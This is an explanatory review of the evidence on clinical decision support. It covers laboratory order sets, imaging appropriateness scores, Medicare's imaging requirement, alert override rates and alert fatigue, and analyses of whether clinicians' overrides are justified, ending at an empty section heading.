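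Fewer tests could mean more missed diagnoses, so the ELMO researchers designed the trial to detect a 1-percentage-point increase in diagnostic errors. Clinicians reviewed 8,169 new diagnoses for signs of a possible delay, without knowing which group each patient was in. They found possible errors in 2.4 percent of patients in the order-set group and 3.0 percent in the other group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.4 points fewer errors to 0.05 points more, which excludes a 1-point increase.

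This is good evidence that the order sets did not delay many of the diagnoses that doctors eventually made, but weaker evidence about diseases that nobody had yet found. The trial plan included interviews with a sample of patients, because some errors never appear in the medical record, but the published result relies on a review of records. A doctor who orders fewer tests has fewer chances to come across an unexpected disease, so undiscovered diagnoses might affect the comparison between the groups, although Delvaux and colleagues argue that they should not. Longer follow-up would help settle this.

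### Appropriateness scores for scans

Decision support for imaging usually relies on appropriateness scores. An expert committee rates each combination of a scan and a reason for ordering it, such as a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head for a headache, from 1 to 9. Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging*, give the categories used by the European Society of Radiology. A score of 7 to 9 means the scan is usually appropriate, 4 to 6 that it may be appropriate, and 1 to 3 that it is usually not appropriate. The software often displays these categories in green, yellow and red, with the scores of alternative scans.

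The score reflects the committee's judgement of how risk and benefit balance for that kind of patient. Like a reminder rule, it does not distinguish between patients with the same recorded reason for the test, apart from any adjustment for age and sex. The advice is therefore only as specific as the list of reasons the clinician has to choose from.

A systematic review led by Caroline Goldzweig, *Electronic Health Record-Based Interventions for Improving Appropriate Diagnostic Imaging* (2015), covered 23 studies of software that used electronic records to improve the ordering of scans. Only 3 were randomised trials. HealthDay (2015) reported the review's pooled effect sizes as −0.49 for inappropriate ordering and −0.13 for the total use of scans. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.2 is a small one. Under a standard conversion, an effect of −0.49 would reduce a 30 percent rate of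 inappropriate scans to about 15 percent.

Goldzweig's team found signs that hard stops worked better than advice a clinician could dismiss. That is plausible, because getting past a hard stop takes another person's time as well as the clinician's. But a hard stop can delay or prevent a scan that the patient needs. The few studies that assessed harms reported dissatisfied physicians and fewer appropriate tests. The team wanted more data on harms before recommending widespread adoption.

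The effect of restricting a test can depend heavily on who is exempt. Zare and colleagues describe a Canadian hospital that added appropriateness criteria to its orders for the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. Weekly orders fell from 386 to 151, then rose to 241 when the hospital gave certain specialists unlimited access again. Some of the earlier reduction may have come from tests that specialists considered necessary or from tests that they ordered out of habit, but it is impossible to tell which from the number of orders alone.

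Clinicians can follow a rule more closely without ordering fewer scans. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* describes a randomised trial at an urgent care centre between April 2012 and December 2013. When clinicians ordered a foot or ankle X-ray, half of them received advice based on the Ottawa Ankle Rules, a short set of criteria for deciding which injured patients need an X-ray. Those who received the advice followed the rules more often but also used more ankle X-rays.

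Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, cite several studies without random assignment in which likely inappropriate scans fell by 50 to 80 percent after a hospital introduced decision support. They tested this in a randomized trial at Aurora Health Care, the largest health system in Wisconsin. For a year from December 2016, a random half of 3,511 doctors and other clinicians received advice when they ordered expensive scans, mainly CT and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

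The software scored the orders of both groups, but only clinicians in the advice group saw the scores. For most of the trial, a pop-up appeared when an order scored below 7 and an alternative scored higher. The clinician could keep the order, cancel it or switch to an alternative. The original order stayed in place unless the clinician changed it, which is the reverse of UCLA's HbA1c alert.

Clinicians in the comparison group ordered an average of 17.0 scans that would have triggered the pop-up. The advice reduced this number by 1.1, or about 6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.1 fewer scans). The reduction was clearest for CT, at 9 percent. For MRI, the estimated reduction was 3 percent and could easily have been due to chance.

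The total number of expensive scans did not change significantly, but the trial could not have detected the change that its main result implies. Scans that would have triggered the pop-up made up about 16 percent of all expensive scans. If clinicians had dropped 1.1 of them and replaced none, the total would have fallen by 1 percent. The confidence interval for the total ran from a 5 percent decrease to a 2 percent increase, both approximate. The trial is therefore consistent with a small saving but gives no reason to expect a large one.

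Even the 6 percent reduction may not all reflect better care. Doyle and colleagues warn of "indication gaming", in which a clinician keeps the scan but records a different reason for it. A head CT for a headache scores 3, but the same scan scores 9 for a thunderclap headache, which is sudden and severe and can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. Changing the recorded reason would remove the order from the count of poorly rated scans, but the patient would still get the same scan. The change could also be legitimate, if the pop-up prompted the clinician to describe the symptoms more accurately.

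Clinicians who had ordered the fewest poorly rated scans before the trial reduced them by 36 percent, compared with 7 percent among those who had ordered the most. But the first group's reduction was only 0.25 scans per clinician, compared with 3.6 in the second. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, most of the possible reduction would come from a minority of clinicians, who also see the pop-up most often.

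### The American attempt to require advice

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, tested decision support on a large scale in the Medicare Imaging Demonstration. The project found little or no effect. The system could not rate about two-thirds of the orders for the scans it targeted. According to Doyle and colleagues, researchers believe this severely limited what the project could achieve. If advice covered only a third of orders and halved the inappropriate scans among them, it would prevent only about a sixth of inappropriate scans overall.

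Aurora avoided much of this problem by making clinicians choose a reason from a list. Fewer than a quarter of its expensive scans went without a score. In a German trial, Kroencke and colleagues installed the European software at four university hospitals, one of which let doctors type their own reason if they did not like the suggestions. The software could score only 16 percent of ordering sessions there (6,767 of 42,855). Training and added synonyms did not solve the problem, and the researchers excluded that hospital from the trial.

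Lists have drawbacks of their own. Doctors at the German hospitals found them cumbersome, and common reasons for a scan, such as follow-up after an operation, were missing at first. Many combinations of cancer diagnoses and scans had no rating, so local experts had to write them. Kroencke and colleagues had expected the installation to take 2 months, but it took 26, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

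Under a 2014 US law, the Protecting Access to Medicare Act, Medicare would pay for an expensive outpatient scan only if the clinician ordering it had consulted appropriateness criteria through approved software. The clinician did not have to follow the advice, so Aurora's software met the requirement even though it let clinicians keep any order, however low its score.

The requirement never took full effect. It was still due to start in January 2020 when Doyle and colleagues published their trial in 2019. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, instead began a testing period without penalties and then extended it. In its payment rule for 2024, the agency paused the programme and withdrew the regulations because it had found no workable way to check the consultations while processing claims. The withdrawal did not repeal the 2014 law, which only Congress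 can do.

Supporters of a requirement could point to estimates, cited by Doyle and colleagues, that as much as 30 percent of diagnostic imaging in the United States is unnecessary. In 2014, Medicare patients had an average of about 0.9 expensive scans each, at a total cost of more than $4 billion, not counting the further care that scans can lead to. A hospital that earns money from each scan also has little financial reason to install software that discourages scans. Writing about laboratory tests, Delvaux and colleagues similarly argue that doctors will not give up low-value care without economic incentives as well as guidance.

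Decision support need not burden clinicians heavily. At Aurora, scoring an order usually took one or two seconds, and clinicians saw a pop-up only for a minority of expensive scans. Chepelev, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Appropriateness of Advanced Diagnostic Imaging*, also reported that scans were more appropriate after the introduction of the kind of software the law required. Some of these researchers worked for Change Healthcare, a health technology company, so the randomised trial at Aurora gives a more dependable estimate of the effect's size.

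The main argument against the requirement is that this effect is small. If Medicare's clinicians responded as Aurora's did, and dropped every scan that the advice discouraged, the number of expensive scans would fall by about 1 percent. That would save about $40 million a year on spending of $4 billion, before the cost of the software. The saving could be larger if unneeded scans lead to a lot of further care, or close to nothing if clinicians mostly switch to other expensive scans or change the reason they record for the scan.

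A national requirement would also make every hospital pay to install and maintain the software, including hospitals whose clinicians already order scans appropriately. Clinicians would have to complete a consultation even for scans that the criteria don't rate, when it could not help them. Tying payment to the consultation rewards a hospital for completing it, whether or not anyone uses the advice.

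The evidence supports using this software where its ratings cover most orders, but it is too weak to justify making every clinician consult it. Blocking poorly rated scans might cut more unneeded ones, since blocking orders seems to work better than advising against them. But it would also make errors in the ratings more dangerous, and researchers have rarely measured how many needed scans such a rule would prevent.

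## How often are alerts overridden, and what causes alert fatigue?

Clinicians override most of the alerts they see. Most of the data come from drug-safety alerts, which warn prescribers about allergies, doses or drug interactions. In most studies, clinicians override between half and nearly all of these. Override rates for alerts about tests vary even more, from about 10 to almost 90 percent. Alert fatigue is the usual explanation, but researchers seldom measure it directly, and many overrides look like reasonable responses to alerts that are repeated, badly timed or wrong.

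### Override rates for drugs and for tests

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and concluded that clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. The main exception was serious overdose warnings, 27 percent of which were overridden by doctors at a hospital in Birmingham. The same doctors overrode 53 percent of minor overdose warnings and 93 percent of minor interaction warnings. At a Boston hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50 to about 75 percent in five years.

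Later reviews give similar figures. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found override rates of 46.2 to 96.2 percent in 23 studies. For drug interaction alerts alone, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated an average override rate of 79.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Some studies appear in more than one review, so the reviews are not fully independent, but they show no sign that clinicians have become more willing to accept drug alerts over the past 20 years.

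These figures may not apply to advice about tests. Accepting a drug warning can mean finding another treatment, whereas accepting advice about a test usually means adding or cancelling a single order. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared drug alerts with reminders among the same 112 primary care clinicians at health centres in and around New York City. The median clinician accepted 19.4 percent of reminders but almost no drug alerts. The reminders covered vaccinations and record-keeping as well as tests, so the comparison does not isolate advice about tests.

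In the Boston trial of repeat-test reminders, doctors overrode 31 percent of the reminders. A similar alert was much less successful at a Croatian university hospital, according to *Effectiveness of minimum retesting intervals in managing repetitive laboratory testing*. The software produced 106,780 alerts, and clinicians cancelled only 13.0 percent of the tests concerned. They cancelled 48.3 percent of repeated autoimmune tests but only 8.9 percent of repeated blood counts and clotting tests.

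At Yale New Haven Hospital, an alert discouraged testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, if the patient had taken a laxative in the past 24 hours. The laxative might explain the diarrhoea, and some people carry the bacterium harmlessly. *A mixed-methods study assessing the performance of a clinical decision support tool* (Peaper, Rathod and colleagues, 2025) grouped the alerts that one clinician received about one patient within five minutes into a single "interaction". Clinicians kept the order in 74.5 percent of interactions.

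| Alert | Unit counted | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat HbA1c test within 30 days (Sarkisian and colleagues) | Patient | 10% |
| Repeat laboratory test, Boston (Bates and colleagues) | Alert | 31% |
| *C. difficile* test after a laxative (Peaper and colleagues) | Interaction | 75% |
| Reminders of all kinds (Ancker and colleagues) | Alert, for the median clinician | 81% |
| Repeat laboratory test, Croatia | Alert | 87% |

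Urgency may explain why clinicians overrode the HbA1c and *C. difficile* alerts at different rates. An HbA1c test can nearly always wait a few weeks, but a doctor who suspects a dangerous infection in a hospital patient has a strong reason to keep the order. The default cannot explain the difference, because both alerts removed the order unless the clinician chose to keep it.

### What the rate is a share of

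The Yale alert shows how much an override rate depends on what is counted. Clinicians accepted 42.3 percent of the 3,376 alerts displayed. But they often accepted an alert, ordered the test again and overrode the next alert, all within a minute. A clinician who accepted two alerts and then overrode a third would have an acceptance rate of 67 percent and still order the test. Acceptance was only 25.4 percent when repeated alerts like these were counted as a single interaction.

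Overriding the alert did not always lead to a test either. Clinicians kept the order in 1,913 interactions, and 1,165 of those ended in a completed test. The override rate was 58 percent per alert and 75 percent per interaction, but only 45 percent of interactions led to a completed test. Some patients may have produced no suitable specimen. At another hospital that restricted *C. difficile* testing, staff never collected a specimen for 14 percent of the tests clinicians ordered by override, according to *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*.

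Counting by alert more often makes clinicians look less responsive than they are, because a reminder keeps returning until someone acts on it. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that a screening alert in cancer clinics fired an average of 2.7 times for each time staff completed it, and 12.7 times in one clinic. Even if staff eventually screened every patient, these ratios would give per-alert acceptance rates of 37 and 8 percent.

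The same alerts can produce different override rates, depending on what researchers count. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a small trial of a redesigned alert that recommended a beta-blocker, a heart drug. The alert appeared 106 times to 87 clinicians and concerned 61 patients. Fifteen patients received a prescription, which is 14 percent of alerts but 25 percent of patients, and 16 percent of the clinicians prescribed the drug. Clinicians dismissed only 38 percent of the alerts outright, but the override rate would be 86 percent if it included every alert that did not lead to a prescription.

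Individual clinicians can also differ widely from the average. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) studied an alert at UCLA that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. The median physician responded to 35 percent of the alerts, but a quarter of physicians responded to at most 7 percent and another quarter to at least 72 percent.

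Researchers also disagree on what counts as acceptance. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found that about half the studies they reviewed counted only clicks inside the alert, while the others also searched the patient's record for later changes. In the three studies that used both methods, measured acceptance rose from 26 to 41 percent, from 40 to 66 percent and from 18 to 47 percent when later changes were included. Counting only clicks misses a doctor who closes the alert and then lowers the dose, but searching the record can count changes that the doctor might have made anyway.

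An alert can be useful even if its override rate is high. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* tested an alert that suggested adding a missing diagnosis to the patient's problem list. Clinicians accepted the suggestion 22.1 percent of the time, but without the alert they added the diagnosis 2.3 percent of the time. Conversely, a high acceptance rate can overstate an alert's effect, as it did in the Boston trial.

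### Why rare conditions produce false alerts

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients need a particular test, and that an alert for it has 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The alert fires for 8 of the 10 patients who need the test. It also fires for 5 percent of the 990 who do not, or about 50 patients, so about one alert in seven is for a patient who needs the test.

The problem is the small number of patients who need the test. The same alert is right much more often when the need is common:

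| Patients per 1,000 who need the test | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Raising the specificity to 99 percent would reduce the false alerts in the first row from about 50 to 10, and 45 percent of alerts would then be correct. But to do this, the software may need details missing from the record, such as a test done at another hospital.

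Repeat visits lower the share of alerts that are correct, because a false alert can return at every visit, while a correct one stops once the clinician orders the test. If each patient makes three visits and clinicians order every needed test at the first alert, the software produces 8 correct alerts and about 150 false ones, so about one in 20 is correct. Adding rules also adds false alerts. With 20 rules that each have 95 percent specificity, a patient who needs none of the recommended tests will trigger an average of one false alert per visit.

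Real alerts can be even less accurate than the one in the example. Pharmaceutical Press cites an emergency department study in which only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 percent) were clinically appropriate.

An alert that is right one time in seven can still be worthwhile. If each alert takes 30 seconds to consider, clinicians would spend about 29 minutes on the 58 alerts in the example, or less than four minutes per patient correctly identified. That is not much time to spend preventing a serious omission, but it is a lot for a test of little value. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) quotes a clinician who made the same distinction: "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable."

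The benefit depends on clinicians still reading the alerts. A clinician who reads each one carefully could accept the 8 correct alerts and override the 50 false ones. Another might accept 8 of the 58 at random, and would on average order only about one of the needed tests. Both would override 86 percent of the alerts, although only the second is ignoring their content.

### Overload, desensitisation and reasonable dismissal

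Clinicians can override alerts through either good judgement or inattention, so the override rate alone cannot measure alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking instead for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Few researchers have the data to do this, because someone must judge which responses were appropriate.

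Ancker and colleagues distinguish two possible mechanisms of alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, clinicians receive too much information to separate the useful alerts from the rest. In desensitisation, they respond less and less to an alert as it becomes familiar. Hospitals could reduce overload by showing fewer alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing their appearance. A third possibility is that clinicians still pay attention to alerts but dismiss them because the advice is poor.

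Ancker and colleagues tested the first two explanations using records from January 2010 to June 2013, which covered almost 1.3 million reminders and more than 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8 percent of them, while the other clinicians accepted 26.7 percent. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent lower acceptance rate, for example 14 percent instead of 20 percent.

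Repetition was also associated with lower acceptance. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. For every 5-percentage-point increase in this share, acceptance was 10 percent lower. The number of patients or visits a clinician had each year made no measurable difference, which suggests that the alerts themselves matter more than a busy schedule.

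These results fit the overload explanation but do not prove it. A clinician who dismisses a reminder is likely to see it again, so overriding may cause repetition as well as result from it. Clinicians with sicker patients may also receive more reminders and have better reasons to postpone them. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit a simple account of overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this finding.

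Murad and colleagues followed the depression alert for 41 months and 55,649 visits. For more than a year, physicians responded to it at 50 to 60 percent of visits. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and responses to the depression alert then declined gradually. Physicians who had seen more than 720 non-drug alerts in the past 90 days had 62 percent lower odds of responding than those who had seen fewer than 125. A difference of that size would reduce a 50 percent response rate to about 28 percent.

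The timing makes this stronger evidence for overload than a comparison between clinicians at one moment, and it suggests that the effect can build up over months. But a physician's total number of alerts depends partly on how many patients they see. The study also counted only clicks in the alert, so a physician who discussed depression with the patient but ignored the buttons would count as not responding.

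The evidence for desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues examined six newly introduced reminders and found an early peak followed by a decline in only one, for flu vaccination in older patients. They suspect that more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But they also cite a study of alerts for recruiting patients to a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

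Two more recent studies also found different trends in how often clinicians accept alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes alerts that suggested diagnoses missing from patients' records. Over a year, the share that physicians accepted fell from 72 to 51 percent, then levelled off. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes alerts warning that a patient's genes could slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60 and 66 percent of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no lasting decline, so familiarity alone evidently does not make clinicians stop responding.

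The painkiller study also supports the idea that clinicians dismiss alerts for a reason. Clinicians accepted 40 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before and, based on the published counts, about 96 percent for other patients. A clinician may reasonably think that a drug the patient has already tolerated is less of a risk. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and Davis, 2009) found the same pattern for drug interaction alerts, with 97 percent lower odds of acceptance if the patient had previously received the drug.

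Some alerts reach people who cannot use them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that was meant to make hospital staff check a new patient's home medicines, but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Other alerts appear at the wrong time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a doctor described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and seeing a prompt about resuscitation status, which was not a priority then.

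However, clinicians do not always consider an alert before overriding it. Van der Sijs and colleagues cite a survey in which 22 percent of general practitioners admitted to overriding interaction alerts without checking them. At Yale, a researcher telephoned 100 clinicians just after they had overridden the *C. difficile* alert. Many gave clinical reasons, such as more frequent diarrhoea (48 percent) or current antibiotic treatment (34 percent). But some learned from the call that the patient had taken a laxative, although the alert they had just dismissed included that information.

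Some overrides in the Yale interviews also had little to do with fatigue. In 28 percent of the calls, the clinician was following a senior doctor's instruction to order the test, so a trainee may agree with an alert but not feel free to follow it. Senior doctors who received the alert themselves accepted it in about 40 percent of interactions, compared with about 22 percent for doctors in training.

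Poor alerts and overload probably reinforce each other, since each false alert adds to the number clinicians must read and gives them less reason to read the next one. Determining how often clinicians are right to override alerts requires a separate review of individual cases.

### Attempts to reduce overriding

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that clinicians almost never accept. After one children's hospital did this, pharmacists' override rate for drug-interaction alerts fell from 93 to 86 percent, according to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite. The rate could have fallen that much even if the pharmacists paid no more attention to alerts than before. If they had accepted 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would now accept 7 of 50, which is an override rate of 86 percent. Removing the alerts would still save time, but only a rise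 in the number of useful alerts accepted would show that fatigue had eased.

Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeated reminders for the same patient, which seems promising because repeats are common and clinicians usually override them. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats 87.9 percent of the time. But the study did not test whether removing repeats would make clinicians pay more attention to the remaining reminders. Repeats can also help a clinician who meant to order the test later and forgot.

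Another approach is to rank alerts by severity and reserve the most forceful display for the greatest dangers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports the results at a specialist hospital with three levels of alert:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
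| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels covered different prescribing problems, so the table cannot show how much of the difference came from how the alerts were displayed. Prescribers ignored almost all of the reminders, the least intrusive alerts. Removing them would have eliminated 42 percent of all alerts but only about 1 percent of the stopped prescriptions. Ranking alerts also works only if clinicians agree with the ranks. In one of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 89 percent of the most serious interaction alerts and 85 percent of the least serious.

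Less intrusive alerts interrupt clinicians less but can be easier to miss. The UCLA depression alert did not interrupt physicians, yet their responses still declined as other alerts accumulated. Unobtrusive messages also failed in the Colorado trial, though the more selective ones in LabAlert worked. An unobtrusive alert probably needs to be more accurate than an interruptive one, because clinicians can ignore it without effort.

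Prescribers often do not accept advice even when an alert interrupts them. Hussain and colleagues found that they accepted an average of 38.7 percent of advice from pop-ups and 61.6 percent from other methods. This difference does not show that less intrusive on-screen alerts work better, because of the seven alternatives, four sent the alert to a pharmacist, two used fax or post, and one relied on prescribers to start a review themselves. Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only change that seemed to increase acceptance.

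Pharmacists can discard irrelevant alerts before contacting the prescriber, and a colleague's advice may be harder to dismiss than a pop-up. The success of LabAlert's pharmacy team suggests that the same approach works for tests. However, prescribers accept a higher share of alerts partly because pharmacists have already filtered them, and the pharmacists still have to review the poor ones. At the children's hospital, where many alerts were irrelevant, pharmacists also overrode most of them.

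A better-designed alert can also help. In the beta-blocker trial, clinicians dismissed 38 percent of the redesigned alerts outright, compared with about 71 percent of the commercial ones. They prescribed the drug after 15 of the 106 redesigned alerts and none of the 59 commercial alerts. The trial was too small to give a precise estimate, and 86 percent of the redesigned alerts still did not lead to a prescription.

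Many hospitals require clinicians to enter a reason before they can override an alert. Van der Sijs and colleagues thought this would encourage doctors to reconsider and help the hospital improve its rules. But Hussain and colleagues saw no sign that it led clinicians to accept more alerts. The reasons can also be unreliable. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons for overriding a drug-interaction alert, but in a study that Hussain and colleagues cite, researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36 percent of cases where the prescriber had promised it.

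Some hospitals no longer rely on alerts that clinicians can dismiss. Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023) report in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* that an alert introduced at UNC Medical Center in North Carolina in 2020 did not improve *C. difficile* testing. In May 2022, the hospital switched to a hard stop, which required clinicians to get approval from a senior physician in its antibiotic oversight programme for tests outside the guidelines.

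## When advice and clinician disagree, who is right?

Neither is reliably right. The share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate has ranged from none to all, depending on the alert and the reviewers' criteria. When doctors ordered scans for lung clots against the software's advice, those scans found clots less often than other scans did, but they did find some. Clinicians also accept wrong advice, and they seldom notice when a reminder fails to appear.

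### What an override can add or lose

An override rate cannot show whether a clinician's review makes patients safer or wastes good advice. Suppose software recommends a test for 100 patients, of whom 60 need it, and two clinicians each override 50 of the recommendations. The first turns down all 40 unneeded tests and 10 needed ones, so 90 patients get the right decision. The second picks the 50 at random, so only about 50 patients do. Following every recommendation would have been right for 60 patients, so the first clinician's review adds 30 right decisions and the second's loses about 10.

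If missing a needed test and doing an unneeded one are equally harmful, overriding the advice beats automatic acceptance only when more than half of the overrides are right. But the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose missing a needed test does five times as much harm. When the advice is to add a test, overriding then helps only if more than five in six overrides (83 percent) are right, so even the first clinician, with 80 percent right, does slightly worse than automatic acceptance. When the advice is to drop a test, overriding helps if more than one in six (17 percent) are right, because a wrong override only leads to an unneeded test.

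To estimate how often clinicians are right to override the advice, researchers have asked experts to review patients' records. They have also compared test results when clinicians followed the advice with results when clinicians did not.

### Expert review of overrides

In the Boston trial of repeat-test reminders, Bates and colleagues checked the charts for 137 overrides and found that about 56 (41 percent) appeared justified and 81 did not. If losing a needed test is as bad as repeating an unneeded one, cancelling all these tests automatically would have been better. If it is five times as bad, which is probably closer to the truth for most blood tests, the overrides did more good than harm.

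Stephen Persell and colleagues found a much higher share in a 2008 study of reminders about chronic disease and preventive care. Their software let physicians record a medical reason for not following a reminder. A peer panel reviewed 650 of these reasons and judged about 94 percent appropriate, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. However, physicians who take the trouble to record a medical reason probably have one, so the figure is weak evidence about reminders that physicians dismiss without explanation. The researchers also cautioned that results could differ at other sites, or where physicians have a financial incentive to record exceptions, according to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified*.

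Most other expert reviews concern drug alerts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 84 percent for drug-interaction alerts and from 12 to 87.5 percent for alerts about kidney function. For alerts about duplicate drugs, it was at least 82 percent.

Some of this variation comes from the type of alert. A duplicate-drug alert may appear because a patient takes two strengths of the same drug on purpose, so overriding it is usually correct. The setting also matters. Nanji and colleagues judged 12 percent of overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate among outpatients, but 62 percent in a later study of inpatients.

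The choice of cases can also produce an extreme figure. The 0 percent result came from an intensive care study of overrides for which clinicians gave "inaccurate warning" as their reason, so it does not describe interaction overrides in general.

Each research team also wrote its own criteria. Several accepted "will monitor" as a good reason to override, which favours the clinician if the monitoring never happens. Pharmacists judged the overrides in some studies and physicians in others. Reviewers on the same team applied their criteria consistently, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but another team with different criteria could have reached very different results from the same charts.

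Judgements about whether an override was appropriate seem to reflect real danger. In one intensive care study in the review, inappropriate overrides of dose alerts led to 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 overridden alerts, compared with 1.3 for appropriate ones. A second study, covering several kinds of alert, found a wider gap, with rates of 16.5 and 2.7, but it counted potential as well as definite harm. A reviewer who considers an override dangerous is also likely to see potential harm in it, so the second comparison is partly circular.

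Reviews of overrides leave out the advice that clinicians accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* is an exception. It found that only 28 of 382 emergency department drug alerts were clinically relevant, a low figure partly because the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. But physicians had not overridden 182 of the alerts. Even if all 28 relevant alerts were among those, the other 154 accepted alerts were irrelevant. Accepting an irrelevant alert may do no harm, but acceptance is therefore no better evidence of good judgement than an override.

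### What the scans found

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It can kill quickly, and doctors look for it with a CT scan that exposes the patient to radiation and an injected dye. The Wells score estimates how likely a clot is by adding up points for signs and risk factors. If the score is 4 or less and a blood test called D-dimer is normal, a clot is highly unlikely and the patient usually doesn't need the scan.

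Zihao Yan and colleagues (2017, covered in Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines*) used this rule to compare cases where doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital followed the advice with cases where they overrode it. The emergency department's software calculated the Wells score whenever a doctor ordered the scan, and suggested a D-dimer test first if the score was low. Between January 2011 and August 2013, doctors ordered 2,993 of these scans. They overrode the advice in 589 cases, 563 times by skipping the D-dimer test and 26 times by scanning despite a normal result.

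Scans found a clot 4.2 percent of the time when doctors overrode the advice (25 of 589 scans) and 11.2 percent of the time when they followed it (270 of 2,404). After adjustment for differences in risk factors, the odds of finding a clot were still 51 percent lower when doctors overrode the advice.

Part of the raw gap arises because the adherent group, whose doctors followed the advice, included every patient with a high Wells score. Yan and colleagues therefore also compared only patients with low scores and found a similar result. In that comparison, however, everyone in the adherent group had a raised D-dimer, which itself makes a clot more likely. The study is good evidence that the D-dimer test helps to select patients for scanning, but it does not show that the doctors' suspicions were worthless.

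Overriding the advice probably gained little for the 25 patients with clots. None of them had a normal D-dimer result, so all 25 came from the group whose doctors had skipped the test. If the doctors had followed the advice, the test would probably have shown a raised D-dimer in most of these patients, who would then have had a scan anyway. But some of the other 538 patients had a scan they could have avoided with a cheap blood test.

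In two other studies, the relative difference in yield was smaller:

| Patients scanned | Yield when doctors followed the Wells rule | Yield when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients, Boston | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Emergency patients at another teaching hospital | 19% | 11% |
| Inpatients in an urban health system | 18.3% | 14.2% |

The figures for the second hospital come from *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems*, which covered 1,566 patients scanned in 2018 and 2019. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards from medical records, so these doctors may not have seen any advice to override. When doctors had apparently relied on a hunch, with no mention of a rule and no D-dimer test, the yield was 15 percent, only a little lower than with the Wells rule.

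The inpatient study, *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support System on Computed Tomographic Pulmonary Angiogram* (2024), found that doctors overrode the advice for 44 percent of scans, and those scans detected 151 of the 401 clots. The advice may be less useful in hospital, where surgery, infection and cancer often raise D-dimer levels.

None of the three studies counted clots in patients who never had a scan. If doctors followed the advice for another 1,000 patients, found normal D-dimer levels and ordered no scans, the yield would be the same whether five of those patients had a clot or none did. A doctor who scans only the most obvious cases can also raise the yield but miss more clots. To find out whether the advice is safe, researchers would have to follow the patients without scans and count the clots that appear later.

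The inpatient study offers limited evidence on whether the advice led clinicians to miss clots. After the advice began, scans fell from 17.5 to 16.2 per 1,000 admissions, while the share that found a clot rose slightly from 15.2 to 16.5 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 2.7 clots found per 1,000 admissions in both periods. Many newly missed clots would probably have lowered that figure, although a change in the mix of patients could have hidden the drop.

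### Accepting wrong advice

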